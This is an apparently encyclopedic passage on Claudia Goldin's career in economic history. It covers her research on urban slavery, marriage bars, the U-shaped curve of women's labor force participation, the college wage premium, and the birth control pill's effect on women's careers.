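# Claudia Goldin's Career in Economics

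## Cornell and Chicago, 1963–1972: training as an economic historian

Claudia Goldin (born 1946) is an American economic historian and labor economist at Harvard University. She is best known for reconstructing two centuries of women's work and pay in the United States, research that won her the 2023 Nobel Prize in economics. Before turning to that subject, she spent years studying the economics of the American South. Her doctoral training was in that field, and her first book was about slavery in Southern cities.

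### Economic history before and after cliometrics

Economic history was an established field long before economists brought equations to it. Its practitioners came from history departments as well as economics departments, and many of them were unfamiliar with formal models and statistical estimation. Around 1960 a group of young economists set out to bring these methods into the field. They called their work the new economic history, or cliometrics, which Goldin (1995) defined in *Cliometrics and the Nobel* as the application of economic theory and quantitative methods to the study of history. The word combines Clio, the name of the muse of history, with "metrics," for measurement.

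The new methods took over quickly. According to a count Goldin cites, about 10 percent of the articles in the regular issues of the *Journal of Economic History* were cliometric in 1956–60, 43 percent in 1966–70 and 72 percent in 1971–75. She entered graduate school in 1967, in the middle of this rise. Established scholars had resisted, regarding the newcomers as theorists who knew few facts and had no feel for the past. In her view, they objected to the results as well as the methods, because the results contradicted much that historians had long agreed on.

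Robert Fogel, who became her dissertation adviser, had produced one of the most provocative of those results. He had studied at Johns Hopkins under Simon Kuznets, who, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine, taught him how to correct incomplete data and trace the effect of errors in them. Fogel's own dissertation examined the common claim that railroads had been indispensable to American growth. He pointed out that anyone who made this claim was already imagining a country without railroads, and he proposed to describe that country explicitly, with numbers, in an exercise called a counterfactual.

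Fogel estimated how much smaller the economy of 1890 would have been if freight had moved by river, canal and wagon instead of rail. Moving wheat, corn, pork and beef from the Midwest to the East by water would have lowered gross national product by less than 0.6 percent. Adding the shorter hauls from farms to midwestern markets brought the loss on farm goods to just under 2 percent. Farm goods were about a quarter of rail freight, so *In Memorium*, an obituary by three of his former students (Costa, Goldin and Margo 2013), multiplies by four to reach a total of 6 to 7 percent. In 1995 Goldin had seen no obvious reason why the factor should be exactly four. A loss of that size is not trivial for a single invention, but it is far smaller than people had been led to expect by descriptions of the railroads as "indispensable."

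### From bacteriology to economics

In junior high school, Goldin read Paul de Kruif's *Microbe Hunters*, a popular 1926 book about scientists who investigated infectious disease, and decided to become a bacteriologist. According to her autobiographical essay, *The Economist as Detective*, she then attended the Bronx High School of Science, took a college bacteriology course at Cornell University in the summer of 1962, and enrolled at Cornell the next year, intending to major in microbiology.

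Goldin told Levin (2023), in *Breaking Barriers*, that she arrived at Cornell knowing nothing about economics and not enough history, so she began sampling other subjects. In her second year she took a course with Alfred Kahn, an expert on regulation who later ran the federal Civil Aeronautics Board and deregulated the airlines. His field was industrial organization, the study of how firms compete and how governments regulate them. Kahn openly delighted in using economics to uncover hidden things. Goldin compares the effect on her to that of de Kruif's stories, and she changed her major. She also attended Walter LaFeber's lectures on American foreign policy, in a class of about 250, and felt that he was speaking only to her.

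Women made up about a quarter of Cornell's undergraduates when Goldin studied there, according to *Claudia Goldin* (Engerman 2014), a tribute by an economic historian who met her soon afterward. Goldin wrote her undergraduate thesis on industrial organization and received her BA in 1967.

### Becker and Fogel at Chicago

She went on to the University of Chicago to continue studying the same subject, which George Stigler, Ronald Coase and others taught there. The program required economic history, which she had not planned to study. In *Studying ‘why women are interesting, and men are boring’*, an interview with the Harvard Gazette, she recalled being one of two women in a class with about 45 to 50 men, at a time when the economics faculty had no women. She said her professors did not care that she was a woman, only what she had to contribute. She did very well there, so her account may not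 hold for everyone who applied or enrolled.

Gary Becker, who extended economic reasoning to subjects such as the family, was one of two teachers who shaped how Goldin worked. He arrived at Chicago after she did and made her his research assistant. She told Romero (2014), in *Claudia Goldin*, that he was in many ways her greatest influence and that she still heard him asking, "Is this an equilibrium?" An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to act differently, given the prices they face and what everyone else is doing. To answer Becker's question about a historical change, an economist has to explain who was choosing what and why the choices fitted together. Becker also taught her to simplify. He used "the finest, sharpest scalpel to cut away everything that doesn't matter", she told the University of Chicago Magazine. She admitted to an urge to put back what he had cut, but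 she valued the small, clear model that remained.

Goldin learned measurement from Fogel. Students in his course built models of historical episodes and then worked out what data they would need to test them. Costa, Goldin and Margo call his regular procedure the Fogel system. He began with a large question that mattered in the present, restated the dominant answer in the literature as a counterfactual, and tried to settle the matter with a single number. They also remember him as unusually generous, encouraging students to pursue their own ideas and criticizing them gently.

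Goldin has long described herself as a detective modeled on Sherlock Holmes. Holmes gathers what he can in the rough parts of town and then looks for a theory that fits, while Goldin searches archives. The comparison reflects her interest in original records but leaves out some of her Chicago training. She told the Harvard Gazette that she works out how to model a problem before deciding which sources to use, whereas Holmes, as she reminded Romero, thought it senseless to theorize before having some facts. She probably does both, in an order that depends on the problem.

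### Slavery in the cities

Her dissertation began as a term paper for Fogel's course. A roommate who studied history had led her to Richard Wade's *Slavery in the Cities* (1964), a study of the urban South before the Civil War. Enslaved people in towns often lived apart from their owners, and some hired out their own labor. Wade argued that slavery could not survive in cities under these conditions. His argument seemed to fit the data, since the slave population of southern cities shrank in the 1850s while slavery as a whole was growing.

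The debate over urban slavery bore on a larger question, whether slavery would have ended without the Civil War. Earlier in the century the historian Charles Ramsdell had claimed that slavery would have died out by itself within a generation or so, which would make the war a needless tragedy. Cliometricians had already attacked part of this view. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, recounts how Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, in a paper first given in 1957, treated the purchase of a slave as an investment and estimated the return. Their estimates were 4.5 to 6.5 percent a year for men on typical cotton land and 7 to 8 percent for women, whose children also became the owner's property. Other investments of the period paid about 6 to 8 percent. But, as Sutch explains, profitability could not show whether slavery would last, because if the work of slaves had become less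 valuable, their price would have fallen until owning them was profitable again. A retreat from the cities looked like a different kind of evidence that slavery was failing wherever the economy became modern.

Goldin's reply starts from an ambiguity in the population figures. The number of slaves in a city can fall because employers there want fewer of them at any given price, as Wade's account implies. It can also fall because the price has risen and city employers are outbid, even if they want slaves as much as before or more. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on prices as well as population. Goldin collected data on slave prices and occupations from archives across the South. When Fogel asked for her travel receipts, she had none because she had hitchhiked or found rides.

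Her argument depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut the quantity they want when the price rises by 1 percent. When the price of slaves rose, city employers could often hire free workers instead, many of them immigrants, while cotton planters had no comparable substitute. City and countryside drew on the same enslaved population, so a cotton boom raised the price for both, and city employers who could hire free workers did so.

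An invented example shows how a city's slave population could fall even as demand for slaves there rose. Suppose a city holds 10,000 slaves and the surrounding countryside 100,000. Over a decade, demand rises by 20 percent in both places, so buyers would want 132,000 slaves at the old price. The enslaved population has grown only to 126,000, so the price must rise until buyers want 6,000 fewer. Suppose also that the elasticity of demand is 1.0 in the city and 0.1 in the countryside, with all changes measured from the starting numbers. A 30 percent price increase then cuts demand by 3,000 in each place. The countryside ends with 117,000 slaves and the city with 9,000, a tenth fewer than it had at the start. If the city's elasticity had also been 0.1, both populations would have grown by about 14.5 percent.

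The elasticities in the example are close to the ones Goldin found. In her dissertation, *The Economics of Urban Slavery*, on which the book is based, Goldin (1972) fitted demand equations to data for 1820 to 1860 and estimated an elasticity of about 0.1 in rural areas and about 1.0 in urban ones. The estimates below cover eight of the ten cities she studied and include the national figures for comparison.

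| | Elasticity of demand | Yearly growth in demand, 1840–50 | Yearly growth in demand, 1850–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 1.64 | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| St. Louis | 1.64 | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| New Orleans | 0.75 | −1.3% | 0.1% |
| Baltimore | 0.54 | 0.1% | −0.5% |
| Charleston | 0.53 | 4.2% | −1.9% |
| Richmond | 0.47 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Savannah | 0.12 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Mobile | 0.09 | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| United States | 0.10 | 2.9% | 2.6% |

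"Growth in demand" here means the change in the number of slaves employers would have wanted if the price had stayed the same. By that measure, demand was still rising in the 1850s in all of the ten cities except Baltimore and Charleston.

Goldin explained the differences by the work slaves did and who else was available to do it. Richmond was the most industrial of the ten cities and received few immigrants. Its slaves were relatively skilled and hard to replace, so demand was steady and not very sensitive to price. In Baltimore, most slaves were women in domestic service. As prices rose, owners kept the women and sold the men, whose skills were less specific. Immigrants also made free labor cheaper, which reduced demand for slaves. Charleston was losing importance as a port. In Louisville and St. Louis, demand was highly elastic, meaning that owners readily sold people away when prices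 rose, and the slave population swung widely with the price.

The swings in the cities' slave populations may be the best evidence against Wade. Goldin found that price response largely accounted for both the sharper urban cycles and the decline of urban slavery relative to rural slavery. If city life had been steadily weakening the masters' control, one would expect a steady decline, not a recovery when slaves became cheaper.

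Not all of her figures fit this pattern, however. Demand in Savannah and Mobile was about as insensitive to price as in the country as a whole, so the contrast between town and countryside holds on average but has large exceptions. In the 1850s, the decade that matters most for Wade's case, only Louisville and Richmond matched the national growth in demand. Growth had nearly stopped in St. Louis, New Orleans and Mobile. Most cities' share of the enslaved population would therefore have fallen somewhat even if their employers had been no quicker than planters to switch to free labor. Goldin noted that variables missing from her equations probably made the estimated elasticities too low, especially for the cities. Correcting that would widen the gap she relied on.

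The equations measure how readily city employers gave up slaves when prices rose, but they don't separate the possible reasons. The presence of free workers is a good reason, but owners who found slaves in town difficult to supervise would also have been quicker to sell, and Goldin's elasticity would include both effects. Some of what Wade described could therefore be right, but the falling number of slaves in cities does not show that urban slavery was dying. Two decades later Goldin summarized her conclusion that slaves "were not incompatible with cities and industry" but had a strong comparative advantage in growing cotton, meaning that owners gained more by putting them to that work than to any other.

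The University of Chicago Press published the study in 1976 as *Urban Slavery in the American South, 1820–1860*. Engerman later judged that its argument had "won the day among historians", unlike other research on slavery at the time. He had reason to be sympathetic, as Fogel's coauthor on *Time on the Cross* (1974), the much larger and bitterly disputed study of slavery that the two men were working on while Goldin was a student. The historians Berry and Harris, in *More to Read on Urban Slavery*, still recommend Wade's book as the best single volume on the subject and list Goldin's as the quantitative challenge to it.

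Economists still study where slaveholders put the people they owned. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, a recent working paper, uses data for 1860 and a model in which owners assign enslaved workers to places and occupations to maximize profit, which is close to Goldin's premise. The paper also finds that where enslaved people lived was correlated with how easy it was to escape, an issue of control like those that had concerned Wade.

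Goldin left Chicago in 1971, before finishing her dissertation, and received her PhD in 1972. She had come to study regulation and competition, but by then, at Fogel's urging, she was calling herself an economic historian.

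## Wisconsin, Princeton and Pennsylvania, 1971–1990: the turn to women's work

Goldin worked in three economics departments before Harvard gave her a permanent post. Goldin (2023), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates her appointments as follows.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1971–73 | Assistant professor, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| 1973–79 | Assistant professor, Princeton University |
| 1975–76 | Visiting lecturer, Harvard University |
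| 1979–85 | Associate professor, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1985–90 | Professor, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1987–88 | Visiting fellow, Industrial Relations Section, Princeton |

Wisconsin attracted Goldin because the editors of the two main American journals of economic history worked there. She had never taught before, and the department gave her a class of more than 250 students. A state trooper cited her under a nineteenth-century law against animals in state buildings for keeping her golden retriever in her office. Partly for that reason, she left after two years for Princeton, which allowed the dog.

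Goldin spent the year at Harvard teaching Fogel's courses at his request. Harvard had recruited him from Chicago, but he chose to spend his first year in Cambridge, England. Goldin told the Harvard Gazette that she was then "a struggling assistant professor at Princeton."

### The Princeton tenure decision

Princeton denied Goldin tenure in 1979. She writes that she was not surprised, since few people there took an interest in her work. The department never asked her to give a seminar in her six years on the faculty, or when it interviewed her in 1971, when she chose Wisconsin instead, and in 1973, when she accepted its offer. She attributes this to the department's low regard for economic history. Hers is the only detailed account, but *Breaking Ground and Exploring New Fields*, Berlin's profile of her in a Harvard student newspaper soon after she moved to Harvard, gives the same outcome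 and date.

Levin, however, calls her the first woman to whom the economics departments at Princeton, Pennsylvania and Harvard offered tenure. Both statements could be true if Princeton made her an offer later and she declined it. This would fit her own statement that at several leading universities she was the first woman in economics either to be offered tenure or to hold it. She was also a visitor at Princeton in 1987–88, when she was already a full professor elsewhere. But Levin gives no date for an offer. The Harvard Gazette and Walker (2018), in *Time Traveler*, name only Pennsylvania and Harvard as places where she was the first woman with tenure in economics. Princeton Alumni Weekly (2023) mentions neither a refusal nor an offer, so it remains unclear whether Princeton ever offered her tenure.

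Pennsylvania hired her without tenure, in a department that valued economic history. The economic historian Richard Easterlin and the demographer Samuel Preston both taught there. Goldin dates her tenure to around 1983, but Berlin's profile gives 1982, and *Ec Seeks to Tenure First Woman Prof* (Palmore, 1989) implies 1984.

### From the South to the family

Goldin's research in the early 1970s followed from her work on urban slavery. She and Frank Lewis, another young economic historian, estimated the economic cost of the Civil War. She told Ashenfelter (2023) in *The Work Goes On* that the results became a page in the *Statistical Abstract*, the federal government's statistical yearbook.

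Economic historians also wanted to know why the South became poor after the Civil War, when its income per head in 1860 had been higher than the Midwest's. In *Interview with Claudia Goldin* (Clement 2004), Goldin said that a large part of the answer was the end of the gang system, an explanation she credited to Fogel and Engerman in particular. This brutal system, in which planters forced enslaved people to work in large teams, had given big plantations an advantage in output that disappeared after emancipation.

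From 1975 to 1977 Goldin held a National Science Foundation grant to compare Black and white women's labor force participation in 1870 and 1880. She wanted to know how slavery had affected Black women's later employment. She also noticed that white women who kept boarders or took in laundry often gave census takers no occupation, while Black women did give one.

At Princeton she began studying the family as a unit, looking at who in a late nineteenth-century household went out to work, who stayed in school, when children left home and where the family lived. In the late 1970s she realized that she had paid little attention to the wife and mother, whose life would change more than anyone else's over the following century. "I neglected her because the sources had", she writes. Records described women when they were young and single, and often again when they were widowed, but contained little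 about their years of marriage.

### An assignment from the NBER

The NBER provided the opportunity to fill that gap. Economists had founded it in New York in 1920 to build up reliable statistics on the American economy. In the late 1970s Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, opened an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and turned the bureau into an umbrella organization whose members belonged to research programs, published working papers and met at conferences. He asked Fogel to run the economic history program, known as the DAE. Fogel put Goldin and the economic historian Robert Gallman on the committee that would choose its research.

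According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Fogel asked the group which subjects had a history that nobody really knew, and Goldin proposed studying women in the American economy. She recalled that most economic historians were then studying men's work or child labor. The committee decided that she would assemble basic statistics on the female workforce from the 1790s to the present, modeled on the early NBER's work on the whole economy.

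Jacob Mincer and Clarence Long had already written about women's employment, and Goldin told Ashenfelter that labor economists had always studied women because women's behavior varied. Nearly all adult men worked whatever the wage, so data on them showed little about how people respond to pay. Married women entered and left employment, and economists could compare those who worked with those who did not. But this research mostly used modern data, and nobody had a consistent record of earlier periods.

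### Work that the census takers missed

Goldin expected to find most of what she needed in published census volumes. Before 1940, however, census takers asked about a person's "gainful" occupation instead of using the modern definition of the labor force, which covers people who are working or looking for work in a given week. A woman who worked 25 or fewer weeks a year might well have answered that she had no occupation.

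Other women worked at home or in a family enterprise, running boardinghouses, sewing by the piece, laboring on family farms or serving customers in shops that carried their husbands' names. Census takers often left such work out, and some wives may have reported no occupation because their neighbors considered that respectable. The official figures therefore understated married women's work most when families produced a great deal at home.

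For the early decades, Goldin used city directories, which listed residents and their occupations. Major cities had published them since the late eighteenth century. A directory normally gave a married man's occupation but not his wife's. If an innkeeper died in an epidemic and the next edition listed his widow as an innkeeper, Goldin inferred that she had probably been helping to run the inn the year before, when the directory listed only him. She called this "hidden market work."

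The inference is reasonable for a business that takes experience to run, though it can't show how many hours a wife had worked. Some widows must have taken over only because they needed the income. Others had worked beside their husbands for years but then sold the business or remarried, so the method misses them. It is better at showing that hidden work was common in certain trades than at measuring it exactly.

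Goldin's corrections raised the estimated participation rate of married women in the 1890s to almost three times the census figure of about 5 percent. Much of the added work took place on farms and in homes, so the size of the correction depends on what one counts as market work.

### The boxes in the National Archives

Goldin needed twentieth-century records of individual women and firms. In 1981 she went to the National Archives in Washington to look for surveys by the Women's Bureau, an agency of the Department of Labor. The catalog was badly incomplete, so a staff member let her search the stacks herself. She told the Harvard Gazette that she judged by the number of boxes for each published bulletin. A few boxes probably meant office correspondence, but many might mean somebody had kept the original questionnaires.

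She came away with five data sets. One let her reconstruct women's working lives before 1940. Another came from a 1939 Women's Bureau survey of offices, carried out mainly to find out how new machinery was affecting clerical workers. The survey covered firms in several cities and industries and recorded their employees' education, experience and earnings.

The office questionnaire had a surprising second page, on which interviewers had asked managers whether they refused to hire married women and whether they dismissed single women who married. They had also asked which jobs were closed to women or to men, whether married men earned more than single men, and whether the firm discriminated by race. No law yet prohibited any of this, and managers answered frankly. Their replies describe stated policy, to which firms could still make exceptions, but few later surveys could have obtained such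 answers.

Goldin used the replies and an earlier survey from 1931 to study marriage bars. In *Marriage Bars*, a 1988 working paper, she estimated that at their height about 75 percent of local school boards had these rules, and that they covered more than half of all office workers. The bars mattered because teaching and office work were the jobs educated women were most likely to want. Employers had largely dropped them by the 1950s, and people soon forgot them.

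Goldin found that some firms had adopted marriage bars before the Depression, and that hard times strengthened them, when many people thought that a married woman was taking a job from a man with a family. The bars were more common in firms that promoted from within and raised salaries with length of service. In such a firm, a typist's pay could keep rising after her output had stopped growing, and a rule that removed women at marriage kept the wage bill down. When young single workers became scarce after the war, the rule became expensive and employers dropped it. This explains the timing well, but prejudice is still relevant, since the same firms did not dismiss men when they married.

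### "Understanding the Gender Gap"

Goldin wrote up the project in 1987–88, during her visiting year at Princeton, and Oxford University Press published it as *Understanding the Gender Gap* in 1990. Shortly before publication, Jeffrey Williamson, an economic historian at Harvard, told Palmore that it "looks like it might be a classic." The book won prizes from the Social Science History Association and from Princeton's Industrial Relations Section, which had hosted her.

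In *Understanding the Gender Gap* (1990), Goldin asked why married women's participation in paid work rose from around 5 percent to 70 percent over the twentieth century. She gave more weight to slow changes that had begun much earlier than to the women's movement or the Second World War, which many readers at the time would have cited. High schools spread rapidly after 1910, and offices hired large numbers of clerks and typists. Girls who finished high school in the 1920s often worked in an office until they married, and many went back to such jobs in their forties, when their children had grown. A change in schooling could therefore take twenty years or more to show up in married women's employment.

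The effect of the war was the hardest part to test. Women's participation in the labor force rose sharply between 1940 and 1950, mostly among women in their forties, but censuses ten years apart could not show whether the war had caused the rise. In a closet near her office at Pennsylvania, Goldin eventually found thousands of work histories that interviewers had collected in 1951, but it was too late to use them in the book. They suggested that the war's effect was small. She and the economist Claudia Olivetti later compared states that had sent larger and smaller shares of their men to the war, and found a lasting increase in participation among better-educated women who had taken white-collar jobs. The war "wasn't the breaking of the dam", she told Romero, but it mattered more than she had concluded in her first paper.

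According to the University of Chicago Magazine, women's earnings rose relative to men's during the Industrial Revolution and again as clerical work grew around 1900. But the ratio stayed nearly flat from the 1950s to the early 1980s, even as many more women joined the labor force.

Part of the explanation is that women returning to work lowered the average experience of working women. Suppose ten women in a town have jobs and average ten years of experience. If ten more take jobs after long absences and have no recent experience, employment doubles and average experience falls to five years. Before the war, more than 80 percent of married women had left work when they married, and most did not return, so many of those who came back later lacked recent experience. Their arrival held down average pay even when no individual woman's prospects got worse.

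Goldin also tried to measure discrimination. She used the term "wage discrimination" for the part of the earnings gap that is not explained by differences in experience, education, time with the firm and similar attributes. To measure it, an economist estimates how much each attribute adds to pay, calculates how large the gap would be if employers rewarded men's and women's attributes equally, and subtracts that figure from the actual gap.

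Goldin attributed at most about 20 percent of the gap between men's and women's pay in manufacturing around 1900 to wage discrimination, and about 55 percent of the gap in office work in 1940. The overall gap narrowed between those dates, but the amount due to discrimination could still have grown. For example, if women in factories earned $55 for every $100 that men earned, a fifth of the $45 gap would be $9. If women in offices earned $70, 55 percent of the $30 gap would be $16.50.

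She attributed the increase to how employers set pay. Many factory workers earned piece rates, so a woman who produced as much as a man on the same task received similar pay. Men still earned more, largely because strength mattered and because firms gave the two sexes different work. Some industries had no women in production jobs. Office work required little strength, and men and women started on similar salaries. But firms kept women out of most jobs with long promotion ladders and men out of dead-end jobs, so their salaries diverged with each year of service.

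This residual is an imperfect measure of discrimination. It can be too large if men had useful skills that the surveys did not record. It can also be too small, because when an employer dismissed a woman for marrying, the calculation attributes her resulting loss of pay to lack of experience rather than to discrimination. The earlier figure is also for factories and the later one for offices, so the increase reflects a change in where women worked as well as in how employers treated them. Still, a rise from 20 to 55 percent is large, and the 1939 questionnaires contain direct evidence of the policies behind it.

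### The U-shaped curve

When Goldin included the hidden work of farmers' and shopkeepers' wives, she found that married women's employment had first fallen and then risen, rather than rising steadily. She had left this pattern implicit in the book and set it out in *The U-Shaped Female Labor Force Function in Economic Development and Economic History* (1994), using American history and data on more than a hundred countries.

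In a poor farming economy most wives work, because production takes place in or near the home. As markets grow, factories and larger businesses take over that production. Men's wages rise, and families can afford for the wife to stop working for pay. The main jobs open to a woman with little schooling are manual ones, and in many societies a wife's factory job brings shame on her husband, who appears unable to support her. For these reasons, married women's participation in the labor force falls. It rises again later, when girls attend secondary school and offices and shops begin hiring women, because these jobs pay better and a married woman can take one without the stigma.

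Economists describe the turn from falling to rising employment among wives with two effects. The income effect is a wife's tendency to work less when her husband earns more. The substitution effect is her tendency to work more when her own wage rises, because an hour at home then means giving up more pay. In an invented example, both spouses' wages grow by 20 percent. Early on, each 1 percent rise in his income might cut wives' employment by 0.9 percent, while each 1 percent rise in her wage adds only 0.4 percent, so employment falls by 10 percent. If office jobs later change those responses to a 0.3 percent cut and a 0.9 percent gain, the same wage growth raises employment by 12 percent.

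The American evidence fits this account fairly well, although the falling side of the curve depends heavily on corrections for work that census takers did not record. The comparison across countries is less secure because it treats poor, middle-income and rich countries at one date as if they were stages in one country's development. If many middle-income countries have laws or religious customs that discourage wives from working, the comparison will produce a U even if no country follows that path over time.

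Later researchers tried to follow countries over time. In *The Female Labor Force and Long-Run Development* (2013), Olivetti studied the United States and other rich economies from 1890 to 2005 and found the U both between countries and within them. In a wider set of countries after 1950, she found that the shape depended on when a country had begun to modernize. Isis Gaddis and Stephan Klasen were more doubtful in *Economic Development, Structural Change, and Women's Labor Force Participation* (2014). In their data, the U changed depending on which national income estimates they used, and it tended to vanish when they used methods that track change within each country. They found that shifts between farming, industry and services moved women's employment in the expected directions, but only by small amounts.

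The U therefore seems to describe the countries that industrialized early, but it is a poor way to predict what will happen in any particular country today. Goldin's own remarks about other places are consistent with this. She told Levin that women's participation remains extremely low in many Middle Eastern countries, and she attributed such differences partly to social norms. In the United States, she told Ashenfelter, women's employment changed slowly enough for customs to adjust. Education and work changed much faster in South Korea, where young women who want careers still face pressure from husbands and families to live as earlier generations did.

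## Harvard and the work with Lawrence Katz, 1990–2012

Harvard decided to offer Goldin a permanent post in November 1989. Palmore reported at the time that the economics department had never had a tenured woman. The year before, five of its nearly 70 professors were women, all untenured. Faculty members thought the lack of role models helped explain why so few women majored in economics. Goldin agreed that seeing a woman with tenure would make a difference to others, and said she was "pleased to be that woman." She arrived in 1990 and, according to Berlin, was the first woman the department had tenured.

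Goldin had enjoyed her decade at Pennsylvania but thought Harvard's department was better. Harvard also let her design her own courses. While preparing one on work and family, she began sorting the twentieth century's college-educated women into five generations with different ambitions. She developed the idea into a book three decades later.

In 1989, a year before moving to Harvard, Goldin succeeded Robert Fogel as director of the Development of the American Economy program, the NBER's economic history group. She ran it until 2017.

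### High schools and the Iowa census

Goldin had told Palmore that she next wanted to study how modern labor markets had evolved since the nineteenth century. She started with education. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard labor economist whom she later married, was trying to explain why American wages had become more unequal since the 1980s. In the early 1990s both were on leave in Washington, he as chief economist at the Department of Labor and she at the Brookings Institution, a research center. She told the Harvard Gazette that they realized they could combine his work on the present with hers on the past.

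The federal government did not collect data on people's education and income until 1940. Goldin found an earlier source in Iowa's 1915 state census, which recorded schooling and earnings as well as religion, ethnicity and property. She and Katz digitized a large sample. While entering hundreds of the records herself, she noticed that many young people in rural areas had spent more years than they needed in common schools, which taught the elementary grades. She took this as a sign that they would have gone to high school if there had been one nearby.

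High schools spread quickly from about 1910 to 1940, in what is known as the high school movement. Goldin reconstructed its progress from state and federal records. The leading states ran in a belt from parts of New England across the Plains and the Mountain states to the Pacific. They were rich and had little manufacturing, and their people were fairly similar in income, religion and ethnic origin. In 1925 young people there were almost twice as likely to finish high school as those in the rest of the country. By 1940 the typical young American was a high school graduate.

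The new graduates competed for office jobs that had once been reserved for a small educated group. By the early 1920s the pay advantage of clerks and typists over production workers had collapsed. Paul Douglas, an economist of the time, suggested three causes: office machines had made clerical work less skilled, immigration had fallen, and more people had the necessary schooling. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007), a draft of the central chapter of their 2008 book, Goldin and Katz concluded that schooling mattered most. Pay had fallen almost as much in white-collar occupations that machines had barely changed as in those they had transformed.

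Goldin found that makers of electrical machinery, aircraft and chemicals were hiring unusually large numbers of high school graduates for blue-collar jobs. Demand for educated workers was therefore growing while their pay advantage shrank, which is possible only if their numbers were growing faster than demand.

Iowa was one farm state, and its returns to schooling in 1915 may not have matched the country's. But Goldin and Katz also collected wage series for engineers, professors, office workers and craftsmen, and in every series pay moved closer to that of less skilled workers between the First World War and the early 1950s.

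### The race between education and technology

After 1980 the college wage premium rose, and by 2005 it was back at about its 1915 level. To explain both the earlier fall and this rise with a single theory, Goldin and Katz used an idea that Jan Tinbergen had proposed in 1974 and that Katz and Kevin Murphy had applied to recent American data in 1992. In this account, new technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers while schools and colleges keep raising the supply, and the premium depends on which grows faster.

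Their model divides workers into a college group and a non-college group. It can be written as

growth of the premium = (demand growth − supply growth) / σ

Demand and supply here are those for college workers relative to all other workers. σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which employers change the ratio of college to other workers when the ratio of their wages changes by 1 percent. If employers can easily replace one group with the other, σ is high, and a shortage of graduates has little effect on their pay.

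Suppose demand grows by 4 percent a year, supply by 2 percent, and σ is 1.6. The formula gives 2 / 1.6, or 1.25 percent a year. Strictly, this is the growth of the college wage relative to the high school wage. If college graduates start out earning $150 for every $100 that high school graduates earn, they will earn about $170 after ten years, so the premium rises from 50 to about 70 percent. If colleges had expanded fast enough for supply to grow by 4 percent too, the premium would have stayed at 50 percent.

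Economists can count graduates and observe wages but cannot observe relative demand directly, so Goldin and Katz assumed that it grew along a smooth trend, with a change of pace in the early 1990s. They then examined how well fluctuations in supply explained fluctuations in the premium. Using wages for 1915, 1940, 1950, 1960 and every year from 1963 to 2005, they estimated σ at 1.64, which means that a 10 percent increase in the relative supply of college workers lowers their relative wage by about 6 percent.

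The model fitted most of the century well. The relative supply of college workers grew by 3.77 percent a year from 1960 to 1980, but by only 2 percent a year from 1980 to 2005. The college wage premium rose by 0.9 percent a year in the later period, which implies that demand grew by about 3.5 percent a year. Had supply kept growing at its earlier pace, the premium would have fallen by roughly 0.2 percent a year. Goldin and Katz, who quipped "it's not technology – stupid," attributed the growing gap mostly to the slowdown in education rather than to computers, which many people blamed.

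The model did not fit two periods. In the 1940s, the premium fell by more than supply could explain, and Goldin and Katz attributed the rest to strong unions, wartime wage controls and high demand for production workers. It again fell by more than supply could explain in the late 1970s, when union contracts that raised wages with inflation protected many workers without degrees. These explanations are plausible, but Goldin and Katz added them after seeing where the model failed.

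### Where the model weakened

Acemoglu and Autor reviewed the book in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, calling it "a monumental achievement" but arguing that its framework could not explain several puzzles of recent decades. Autor then joined Goldin and Katz to update the work in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020). Using data through 2017, they got almost the same σ, 1.62, and confirmed that slower growth in supply explained more of the premium's rise after 1979 (62 percent) than faster growth in demand did (38 percent).

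Rising returns to education accounted for 75 percent of the increase in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 percent between 2000 and 2017. Most of the later increase was in inequality among college graduates. One reason is that a year of graduate school added about 19 percent to hourly pay in 2017, up from about 7 percent in 1980. A model that treats all college graduates as one group cannot explain a widening pay gap between, for example, lawyers and office managers.

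Autor and colleagues also found that growth in demand for college-educated workers had slowed since the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading through offices, which they called puzzling. Goldin and Katz had suggested in the book that demand was still rising rapidly for people with advanced degrees or degrees from selective colleges, but was weaker for other graduates.

Katz extended the data again for a conference of central bankers and economists in August 2025. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz 2025) found that the model fit the data until about 2015. After that the premium stayed flat while the model predicted a further rise, and the error grew after the pandemic. In his slides, Katz listed remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons. He also noted that older software needed explicit instructions and so mostly replaced routine work,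 whereas AI learns from examples and could take over non-routine tasks too.

Other economists have proposed changes to the model. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, describes work by Leila Bengali, Robert Valletta and Cindy Zhao, who found that the premium had been flat since 2000. They concluded that σ had risen because employers now found it easier to use high school graduates in place of college graduates. In the formula, a higher σ means the same gap between demand and supply raises the premium less. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo 2026) keeps the emphasis on technology but proposes that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first and fewer as they age. A burst of invention that began in the 1970s and faded in the 2000s would therefore raise the premium and later let it fall.

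The college wage premium now seems to be falling. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), found that their measure of the premium dropped from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. The usual method of calculating relative demand for college workers implies that it shrank, which had not happened for any sustained period since the series began in 1914. But this method infers demand from wages, supply and an assumed σ. If σ has changed, as Bengali and her coauthors believe, some of the apparent fall in demand comes from using the wrong σ. These findings weaken the book's usefulness as a forecast more than its account of the twentieth century.

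### The pill and women's careers

Goldin and Katz also worked together on women's careers, including studies of business graduates and pharmacists that shaped her later research on pay. In their most disputed paper in this area, *The Power of the Pill* (2002), they argued that the birth control pill helped to cause a rise in women's share of law students and a fall in early marriage among female college graduates. Women made up 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. Almost half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, but fewer than 30 percent of those born in 1957 did.

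Goldin and Katz proposed two ways the pill could have led more women into professional careers. First, a woman starting a long professional training no longer had to choose between abstinence and a serious risk of pregnancy. Second, because the pill let couples delay marriage without delaying sex, more people were still single in their mid-twenties. A woman who put her career first therefore had a better choice of partners when she wanted to marry, even if she had never taken the pill herself.

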